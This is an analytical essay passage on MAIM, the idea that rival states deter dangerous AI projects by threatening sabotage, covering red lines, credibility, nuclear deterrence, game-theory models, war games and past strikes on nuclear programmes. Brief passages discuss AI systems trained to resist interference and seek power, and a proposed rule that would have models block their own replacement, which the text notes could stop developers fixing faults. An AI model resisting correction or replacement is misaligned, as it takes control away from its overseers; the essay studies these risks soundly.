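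Sabotage could bring severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide to accept the risk of future domination rather than risk nuclear war now.

Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat to defend MAIM. Generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid, so Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a threat can work without a precise red line. But if they are right, the example also weakens MAIM, because the same vague threat could deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. It is also unclear how much the threat deterred rivals,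 who may have left the grid alone for other reasons.

China might prefer to steal the American model and catch up, which would be less dangerous than attacking. Delaney notes, however, that China might still fall behind if it had too few chips to use the model fully. The United States could also advance in small steps, without giving China an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that uncertainty about where the limit lies can discourage a rival from going too far. Russia, for example, cannot be sure which incursions into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft.

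The United States might also consider sabotage. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the United States might do if China were first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities. Stokes discusses sabotage and cyberattacks, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He treats bombing as the last and most dangerous option. The idea of attacking a rival's AI project has therefore at least entered American policy debate, although this is little indication of whether a president would order it.

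### Would the leader back down?

Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage over China. Washington could also achieve most of its aims in a world where both countries survive as major powers. If China offered to limit its own projects, American leaders could accept a joint slowdown without appearing to surrender.

American leaders might still refuse. Politicians could call an agreement made under attack a surrender to blackmail, and officials might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" led to nothing. Delaney replies that a gradual escalation would show that China was serious. It would also give both sides time to negotiate, though each attack would make it harder for American leaders to compromise without looking weak.

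The United States might also think it could continue despite the attacks by moving development underground or spreading it across many sites. Building such facilities takes money and time, and China could catch up in the meantime. China could also make American officials doubt that they could still trust their models. A military that suspected tampering might not use a model for its most sensitive work, even if the developer found nothing wrong.

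Wildeford and Delaney question whether the United States should back down at all, because doing so would preserve the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. They describe an alternative in which Washington commits to massive retaliation, hardens its projects and makes its progress hard to judge. They admit this would be risky, but do not think it is obviously worse than MAIM without clear red lines.

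### Red lines that are hard to see

In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis tested MAIM against his seven conditions for deterrence. He agreed that states could not be expected to do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, but found that MAIM had problems meeting most of the conditions.

His first concern is that a red line at fully automated AI research comes very late. The same systems that write ordinary software could start doing AI research, and dangerous results might follow soon after. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. If that gap proved too short, states could use inspections to agree on an earlier red line.

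However, an earlier line would be hard to draw. A model that improves at programming probably improves at AI research too, whatever its developer intended. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and better tools can add abilities after training ends. An early limit might therefore have to cover most frontier development. That would conflict with MAIM's aim of stopping only destabilising projects.

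The line has not become clearer since Abecassis wrote. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) think the early stages of AI improving itself are arguably already visible, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work. If so, the activity MAIM is meant to prevent has begun gradually, and rivals will struggle to say when it became unacceptable.

Inspections could help, but Abecassis finds the argument for obtaining them circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten something unrelated to AI until the rival opened its laboratories, but the rival would have good reason to resist blackmail. If Jason Ross Arnold is right to doubt how well outsiders can observe AI progress, it would be even harder to know when to carry out the threat of sabotage.

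Hendrycks and Khoja think states can start with imperfect intelligence and become more precise as they talk. Laws often use flexible words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour, though Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" alone would be too vague a trigger. If talks failed, they would have states use the first acts of sabotage as a warning.

The argument for leaving a threat vague works best when both sides can recognise a violation once it happens. Everyone would notice a power grid collapse, even if nobody had defined in advance how large a blackout was unacceptable. A company, however, might move from AI-assisted research to automated research without any visible event. A vague threat can still make the company's government cautious, but a worried rival may think its threat has been ignored when the government believes it has stayed within the limits.

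Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these physical activities more easily, and the state enforcing the limit would have more time. But such a limit would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous projects.

### Sabotage that delays but does not stop

MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, because it threatens to make the project fail. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can make failure likely enough to deter a rival. Developers monitor their training runs closely and save copies of their models along the way, so they can often restart from a version saved before the damage.

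Abecassis's main historical comparison is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It physically damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but he says that even this successful attack probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware may be harder to disable completely because different organisations run different machines in different places. These organisations could also switch off equipment to protect it once they detected an attack.

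A loss of 11% would hardly slow a training run. A run that needed four months with all the developer's chips would take about four and a half. A larger loss would matter more, especially early in a project. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work and the developer can neither replace lost chips nor rent others. Losing a third of its capacity on the first day would extend the project to 18 months, enough to meet Delaney's six-month test. If the saboteur waited for better evidence until only four months of work remained, it would have to disable 60% of capacity to cause the same delay.

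Physical attacks can cause longer interruptions than Stuxnet did, as Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres showed. But those sites were close to Iran, in countries with no nuclear weapons, and Amazon's main facilities were elsewhere. According to Mazarr's later summary of the RAND commentary on MAIM he wrote with Rehman and Mueller, neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

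Abecassis also took part in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players acted out an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often used covert sabotage against each other, which slowed both down. But he had not seen a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The outcome of such a game also depends on what the players and organisers assume sabotage can do, so the games are weaker evidence about the effects of real attacks than about how people respond to them.

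Repeated sabotage may become less effective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that each side will learn from attacks and strengthen its defences until no usable method of sabotage remains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the need for concentrated compute, even if sabotage disrupts the largest projects. They therefore expect MAIM to slow AI only temporarily.

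### Is a delay enough?

Whether the threat of delay deters a state depends on the stakes. Abecassis argues that a state will accept a slower and more expensive project if success promises lasting security and failure means domination by a rival. To deter that state, the other side would need to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MAIM would then lose the advantage of deterrence by denial, which is usually less likely to cause escalation than deterrence by punishment.

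The earlier inequality illustrates his point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is worth 1,000 to a state and costs 100. If sabotage reduced its chance of success from 80% to 40%, the expected gain would still be 400. The project would stop being worthwhile only if sabotage pushed that chance below 10%. A delay that leaves eventual success possible will rarely lower the chance that far, unless the rival succeeds first.

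Abecassis acknowledges that leaders may be more cautious than this calculation suggests. Many people avoid a gamble with a high chance of heavy losses even if its average return is good, and a government could reject a project that rivals would probably wreck for the same reason. But fear of being dominated could also make leaders take risks they would normally refuse. They might even let private companies race ahead for fear that intervening would lose them the competition.

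Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a related objection in their RAND commentary. A government that stops its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. This would be a serious weakness if MAIM required a state to abandon all advanced AI, but Hendrycks and Khoja would direct the threat at especially dangerous methods, such as automated research with little human involvement. A state could then give up those methods and keep the rest of its programme. How much it could keep depends on whether outsiders can tell permitted work from forbidden work.

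Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue its project. Protecting a project from sabotage uses money and staff that would otherwise speed up research. If the state keeps going after several warnings, its rivals learn something about its intentions. Sabotage could also give researchers more time to make AI safer or governments more time to negotiate.

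The value of delaying a rival's project depends on whether other projects slow down too. If China trails by six months and delays the American project by six months, it can catch up. If the United States responds with equally effective sabotage, both projects take longer and the gap remains. Delaying both could still make the world safer, but it would not remove China's fear of being behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that countries in a sabotage contest might train AI systems to defeat foreign opponents and resist interference, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. They do not know whether this danger would outweigh the benefit of more time for safety research, particularly since countries might train AI for such contests anyway.

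They also do not reach a verdict on whether MAIM would make war more likely than an open race. MAIM works only if leaders on both sides already believe that a sufficiently advanced project would provoke an attack. A side that does not believe this may continue its project and be surprised by the response. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country watches the other intensely and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an uncontrolled race would create the same suspicions, but without agreed limits or inspections.

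### The conflict over security

MAIM requires each side to be able to see and disrupt the other's project, yet the security measures that protect model weights are designed to prevent that. A project that met RAND's fifth and strictest security level would be hard to steal from, but outsiders would also find it harder to judge its progress or slow it down with covert sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to secure a project against a superpower, and think trying to do so would likely cause escalation. Delaney takes this to mean that people who want MAIM to succeed should not pursue the fifth level of security. A rival that could still see into a project might fear it less, and one that could disrupt it with cyberattacks might not feel driven to use missiles.

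Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect defences to improve, in part because developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. They worry that this would rule out the milder forms of sabotage and leave only physical attack. Suppose a cyberattack had a 60% chance of disabling an ordinary project but only a 10% chance of disabling a hardened one, while a missile strike had an 80% chance against either. A rival state that wanted at least an even chance of success could use a cyberattack against the ordinary project but would need missiles against the hardened one.

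Leaving a project exposed also creates a serious risk that foreign spies will copy its weights and gain a dangerous model too. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney described theft as arguably another way to maim a project, because it reduces the leader's advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly warn that Russia might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. From this point of view, some theft makes war less likely, but it is still a disaster for a company trying to protect its work or a government worried about who else might get hold of the model.

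Other analysts would reduce vulnerability. Mazarr proposes dispersing, concealing and defending AI facilities so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to be able to withstand dangerous developments without having to win the race or stop it.

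Gekker and colleagues propose that the American government also threaten punishment, committing itself to respond to thefts of weights and attacks on AI infrastructure, for example with sanctions. Officials would keep a detailed plan, most of it secret, and publish a shorter statement that left some uncertainty about the response. The threat would make sabotage riskier for foreign states, so it works against MAIM even though both are forms of deterrence.

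Resilience works best against a state that wants to attack because the target looks easy. It does less to deter a state that believes the project will end its independence, because strong defences don't remove that fear. The transition to stronger defences, which RAND thought might take five years, could be especially dangerous, because a rival that saw them going up might act before they were finished. MAIM's defenders have suggested that states could threaten to sabotage a large underground data centre during construction, which would make hardening a red line too.

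Developers could compromise by stopping criminals and routine state espionage while accepting that a superpower could get in if it made doing so its top priority. This resembles RAND's fourth security level. But developers cannot set their defences so precisely. A defence weak enough for Chinese agents to defeat may not keep everyone else out, especially as AI makes other attackers more skilled.

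A country could protect its model weights strongly but let inspectors check its chips and training runs, so that rivals could judge the project without being able to copy the model. This would reduce theft and mistaken alarms. The data centre and its power supply would remain physically vulnerable, and a rival that wanted to stop the project would still have few options short of attacking them.

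## Whether the threat would be carried out, and the risk of war

If only an open attack can stop a project, the threat to stop it works only if the project's government believes a rival would attack. A threat is credible when the state making it has the ability and the will to carry it out. China and the United States each have missiles that can reach at least some of the other's data centres. Whether either would use them is harder to establish, because doing so could start a nuclear war.

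Such a threat is easy to make. But if the rival ignores it, the threatening state has to decide again whether to attack, and by then attacking may look worse than doing nothing. A rival that works this out in advance will not believe the threat. Thomas Schelling's answer was that a state can take a smaller step that might lead to nuclear war, rather than promise to start one, as the United States did when it blockaded Cuba in 1962.

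A leader deciding whether to attack could compare two expected losses. An attack makes sense if

s × q × L > e × N

where s is the chance that the attack stops the project, q the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination, L the loss from being dominated, e the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and N the loss from that war. The figures below are invented, with s fixed at 0.5.

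| Belief of the threatened state | q | e | It attacks if domination is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination unlikely, escalation unlikely | 0.2 | 0.05 | half as bad as nuclear war |
| Domination likely, escalation unlikely | 0.8 | 0.05 | an eighth as bad |
| Domination unlikely, escalation likely | 0.2 | 0.4 | four times as bad |

Few leaders would think domination four times as bad as nuclear war, so the threat in the last row is hardly believable. The one in the middle row is quite believable. Covert sabotage keeps e low, so threatening it is more credible than threatening to bomb, even if sabotage does less damage. The threatened country can raise e by promising to retaliate.

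### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so rivals should usually be able to find a bargain that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why they may fail to find one even when both understand the situation perfectly. A state that is growing stronger may promise to treat its rival well later, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong enough to break it. The declining state may therefore prefer a preventive war now.

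Suppose two states divide something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they go to war, each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war would fall from 70% this year to 30% next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130, to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state could give it the whole 100 this year, but next year would need to offer it only 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20, to avoid a war. Peace is then worth at most 120 to the declining state, so it fights.

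Both states would be better off if the rising one could guarantee its rival 40 next year. The declining state would get 140 in total instead of 130, and the rising state 60 instead of the 50 it could expect from war. They fight because nobody can enforce the guarantee.

This happens only if the shift in power is large and the losses from war are fairly small. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, next year's offer would be 40 and peace could be worth 140. If each side lost 100 in a war, as it easily might in these units if the war were nuclear, fighting would be worth only 40 and the declining state would accept almost any peace.

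A country on the way to a decisive advantage in AI is in the position of the rising state. It could offer its rival a share of the economic benefits and promise never to attack, but once it had the advantage, the rival would have to rely on that country's goodwill.

### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses a framework of variables to assess whether the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause a preventive war. It assumes that rapid progress will continue and examines its political effects. The theory of preventive war suggests six factors a government would weigh.

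| Variable | Pressure to attack rises if leaders expect | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | A rival to gain the power to dominate them | Disputed, mainly because nuclear deterrence may survive |
| Speed | The shift to take months, not decades | Depends on how far automated research accelerates progress |
| Durability | The leader to keep its advantage | Spying, distillation and open-weight models help rivals catch up |
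| Effect of an attack | A long delay to the rival's project | Chips take time to replace, but developers keep backups and have other sites |
| Cost of an attack | Little retaliation | China and the United States both have nuclear weapons |
| Alternatives | No other way to close the gap | A state could steal the model, speed up its own work or negotiate |

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

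That result is the opposite of the usual expectation that a desperate runner-up would attack the leader. This is probably because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it. A runner-up would have to attack a nuclear power based on a forecast. But the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, so a monopoly worth defending is not enough to cause a war.

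Discussing a later RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Import AI concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. By the theory's logic, the leaders most likely to attack would be those who expect the shift in power to be large, fast and permanent, and who think an attack would work. This makes it hard to advise governments, because officials who don't take powerful AI seriously will not prepare for it, but persuading them to do so could also persuade them that a rival's project is worth attacking.

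Experts also disagree about which stage of the race is most dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security, and a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it must strike first. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which is hard to combine with strong security and governments' fear of espionage.

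Besides leaders' inexperience with superintelligence, Rendall and colleagues give a practical reason for a state not to attack: neither cyberattacks nor strikes on data centres would necessarily eliminate a rival's programme. They also note that a government that dismisses superintelligence is unlikely to start a war over it. However, such a government may also ignore the danger of losing control of its own systems.

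They also worry that AI could cause a war without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. Competition over AI adds to the tension over Taiwan, so a crisis there could become a war more easily. Because governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, both sides might expect to win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Military AI could shorten the time available for decisions, and a nuclear-armed state that feared it was falling behind might let machines take part in launch decisions.

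These dangers could raise the chance of war even if a deliberate threat to attack data centres were empty, but they do not make that threat more credible.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The motive for an attack is much weaker if AI cannot protect a country from nuclear retaliation. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that it cannot. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy almost every enemy weapon at once, and the attacker could never test the whole operation. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would face similar obstacles. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

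Simple arithmetic supports his point about complexity. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 missiles, there would be an 87% chance that at least one survived. At 99.9% per missile, the chance would still be 18%.

The calculation is weaker if AI could disable the command system that all 200 missiles depend on, because their failures would not be independent. Disconnected networks and alternative ways to launch are therefore important to Fearon's case. His argument may hold for a well-prepared nuclear power but not for one with a small or badly protected arsenal.

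If nuclear deterrence survives, a country that trails in AI has less to fear and less reason to attack. Attacking would also remain very dangerous, because the leader could still retaliate. Both make the threat behind MAIM less credible. The threat is most credible when the trailing state believes that both nuclear arsenals still work today but that AI will soon neutralize its own deterrent. Even then, the trailing state would have to risk nuclear war to carry out the threat.

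In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that the belief could lead to an attack even if a disarming strike were technically impossible. Whether Chinese and American leaders hear and accept Fearon's argument may therefore matter more for peace than whether it is true. Mueller is more concerned that AGI might help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves, dangers that nuclear deterrence does little to prevent.

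### Game models of sabotage, racing and restraint

Researchers have also used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, to work out when rivals would attack, race or hold back. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates with a nuclear arms race. A state gives up 1 to build weapons and can take 2 from its rival if it alone has built them. If only one state builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither builds than if both do.

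*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies this structure to the United States and China. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in a single round the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. This table uses invented payoffs to show how that happens, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
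| **The United States cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sabotage gives the United States a payoff of 5 instead of 4 if China cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if China sabotages. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating.

Repeated play can rescue cooperation, because a state that cheats today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. If w is the chance of another round, and one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, holding back is worthwhile when

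w ≥ (5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = 25%

Root nevertheless finds that repeated play makes competition worse in his models, as do destabilising "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. By the same formula, a powerful new weapon could cancel the usual benefit of repetition. If sabotaging alone secured a breakthrough worth 20 instead of 5, w would have to be at least 16/19, or 84%, to preserve that benefit. A state that expects its rival to strike also has reason to strike first.

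In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon find a related weakness in verification. In their model, states first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, they comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Detection deters cheating because the other side can punish it in later rounds. As AGI appears to get closer, fewer rounds remain for punishment, and eventually the only penalties that matter are those that would still apply after AGI arrives. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but not by a state whose main aim is to reach AGI first.

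In Root's last model, the countries also share risks, such as misuse of AI or loss of control, which can create conditions for cooperation. For example, if these risks lower every payoff in the table by 2 except when both countries cooperate, sabotaging a cooperative rival gives 3, less than the 4 from cooperating. But if the rival sabotages, sabotage still loses less than cooperation, at −1 instead of −2. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are now both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

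### From a race to a moratorium

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study racing instead of sabotage. In their model, two equally informed countries choose once, at the same time, between a cautious strategy and an accelerated one that neglects safety and would produce a riskier AGI. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets the larger benefit, but the other still gains something from using the technology later.

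If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both countries accelerate. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the change. The winner gets 100 and the loser 20. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. A hurried AGI harms both countries by D, whoever builds it.

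| Harm, D | Both cautious | You accelerate alone | You stay cautious while the rival accelerates | Both accelerate | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 76 | 28 | 50 | Both accelerate |
| 60 | 60 | 36 | −12 | 0 | Both cautious, or both accelerate |
| 150 | 60 | −36 | −84 | −90 | Both cautious |

If the harm is below 30, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Between 30 and 120, each wants to match the other, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Above 120, each prefers caution even if its rival accelerates. People who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore mostly disagree about how harmful a hurried AGI would be and how much a country gains by winning.

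*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to pause or race, and the best choice depends on the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the damage an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, and that pausing carries none.

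The results fall into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because they think a catastrophe would be too damaging. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's advantage more than a catastrophe, and this is most common when they are almost level. In Trust, both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the trailing state races to overtake it.

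A rough calculation shows how much a state's choice between pausing and racing depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. Suppose also that the state has an even chance of winning if both sides pause, and that if it races alone it is sure to get there first but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing is then worth 0.5 and racing 0.85 − 0.15C, so the state prefers to pause only if C is above about 2.3. If the loser shared enough of the benefits for defeat to be worth 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 1.3. This agrees with the model's finding that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain.

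The conclusion also depends heavily on assuming that a pause removes the risk. If a 10% risk remained during a pause, the threshold in the same example would rise from 2.3 to 8. Governments would need to believe both that AI is dangerous and that a pause makes it much safer.

Roussel and colleagues accept that room for a moratorium is currently limited, but think it is growing as more people worry about losing control. They cite open letters from researchers and polling by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a ban on superintelligence. In that polling, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The letters and polling are better evidence of political pressure than of how Chinese or American leaders weigh catastrophe against defeat.

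| Model | Assumptions that drive the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Root, single round | No future to protect and no shared danger | Both sabotage |
| Root, with shared risks | Misuse, misalignment or proliferation harms both sides | Cooperation becomes possible |
| Abraham and colleagues | One country wins, and both agree on the benefits and risks | Both accelerate if the benefit of winning is greater |
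| Roussel and colleagues | Losing control can be worse than losing the race, and pausing prevents it | A pause can serve each side's interest |
| Sytsma and Moon | Punishment depends on detection and on time remaining | Restraint weakens as AGI approaches |
| Tan | The rival will deploy its system regardless | The size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision |

These models are most useful for identifying which beliefs would have to change for the outcome to change. None of their results is a probability of war. Each government in the models is a single player that knows what it wants, which leaves out disputes between presidents, generals and companies.

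### The Breakwater simulation

Simulations let researchers see how people make these choices under pressure. RAND has developed one called Breakwater, about competition between the United States and China. It explores when a competitor might use cyberattacks, military force or other preventive measures to slow its rival, how expectations about AI affect a competitor's willingness to take risks, and what makes the contest more or less stable.

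RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They may help researchers choose what to test next, but they do not establish how often real governments would attack.

Katzke and Futerman cite another war game about a race to superintelligence, in which the countries that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict. In the exercises that David Abecassis joined, players mostly used covert sabotage. The difference may come from the scenarios. If organisers tell players that superintelligence will be decisive and is almost ready, they give them the belief most likely to cause an attack. Researchers could test this by running the same scenario several times and changing only what players believe about AI.

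### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision about nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials considered stopping China from getting the bomb, and military planners studied options that included bombing. President Kennedy was deeply worried, and in July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

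In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking China's nuclear sites. He said an attack might also miss important sites and would probably only delay the programme. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided in September against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

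American intelligence had made two mistakes that would have mattered in an attack. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from another plant. They also judged in August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year.

Washington's decision not to attack China before its first nuclear test is strong evidence that fear of a rising rival does not always lead to preventive war. China had no nuclear weapons yet, and its alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking down, so an attack carried less risk than it would today. But Washington expected to remain far stronger even after the test, whereas a leader who thought a rival was about to become permanently dominant would face a different decision.

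On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq's nuclear programme. The reactor, near Baghdad, had not yet started operating. The raid eliminated one possible source of plutonium. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned it, but Iraq did not retaliate by going to war with Israel.

Iraq responded to the raid by starting a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi documents and interviews with scientists, concluded that the raid turned a loosely organised weapons effort into a determined one. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

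Not every strike has this effect. Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 and stayed officially silent about it for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and didn't retaliate, and nobody has found a replacement. Silence may have helped, since neither government had to respond to a public humiliation.

The attacks on Iran were much larger. Israel began bombing nuclear and military targets on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and attacked an American air base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. An early American intelligence assessment was that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

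The 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme but made it harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran again in 2026, and in the war that followed, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

| Target | Decision | Delay | What followed |
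|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States did not attack | None | A nuclear test, but no war |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed the reactor | Loss of the reactor and a slower route to a bomb | A larger, secret programme |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed several sites | Months to two years, by American estimates | Missile attacks, less inspection and another war in 2026 |

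The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both do, so the strikes on Iraq and Iran are better evidence about what a strike can achieve than about whether one superpower would attack another. An attack on Chinese or American data centres would also disrupt businesses and hospitals that had nothing to do with the AI project.

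Nuclear programmes depend on material that is hard to make and cannot be copied. Destroying a reactor removes a source of that material, but a developer whose data centre is attacked may still have its model weights and research methods elsewhere. Losing the chips would be more like losing a reactor, especially if the country could not replace them.

A two-year delay may also matter more in AI than in a nuclear dispute that has lasted for decades. In AI, two years could cover several generations of models, enough for a trailing country to overtake the one it had attacked. A government that expected progress to remain that fast might accept risks that would make no sense for a similar delay to a nuclear programme.

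## Assurances and communication between rivals

A government is less likely to attack, steal or build in secret if it expects to be safe without doing so. Threats alone cannot create that expectation. A state that threatens a rival also implicitly promises to leave the rival alone if it complies, and a rival that doubts the promise has little reason to comply. In the case of AI, the promise is hard to believe because a state that gained a decisive advantage could safely break it.

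The earlier inequality gives a rough idea of how believable the promise has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defences stop 60% of attempts, success is worth 100, and the expected penalty is 50. Suppose also that domination would cost the state another 300, that successful cheating would prevent it, and that v is the chance of domination if the state holds back. Cheating pays if

0.4 × (100 + 300v) > 50

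The state will hold back only if it estimates v at below about 8%. If better detection raised the expected penalty to 90, that threshold would rise to about 42%. Better detection therefore lets deterrence work between governments that trust each other less.

### What could bind a winner?

Delaney doubts China would believe an American promise of restraint. The United States has sometimes tried to change governments it thought were challenging its core interests, and most countries value their sovereignty above everything else.

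The winner might still leave its rival alone out of self-interest. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state win almost any dispute, from an "overwhelming" one, which also lets it win while losing almost nothing. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, confronting China could divert resources from a booming American economy and sacrifice trade. It would also endanger American cities if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. An American government that wanted Beijing to trust its promise would have a reason to leave China's nuclear deterrent intact.

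The United States could also build the promise into its AI. A model specification is a developer's description of how its models should behave. Delaney suggests that American specifications could forbid models to help overthrow foreign governments. They could also require models to block any attempt to create a new AI without the same rule, since otherwise the government could train a replacement. But he thinks the United States may refuse to accept such a strict constraint, and he finds it hard to imagine anything it could say or do beforehand that would bind it after victory.

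The proposal has practical problems too. China would need to confirm that secret military models had the same instructions as the published ones, and even then a model may not follow them. A model that did block its own replacement could also stop its developer from correcting a dangerous fault. The rule might be more useful as a warning, because if inspectors found that Washington had removed it, China would learn this while it could still respond.

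Limits on the leader's own projects are more convincing than promises about how it will use an advantage, because limits can keep the advantage smaller. In the earlier example of preventive war, the declining state fought because its chance of winning would fall from 70% to 30% within a year. If the chance fell only to 40%, the rising state would have to offer it 30 points the next year instead of 20. Peace would then be worth as much to the declining state as war, without anyone having to trust a promise. The limits work only if the rival can check them and respond to a breach before the leader gets too far ahead.

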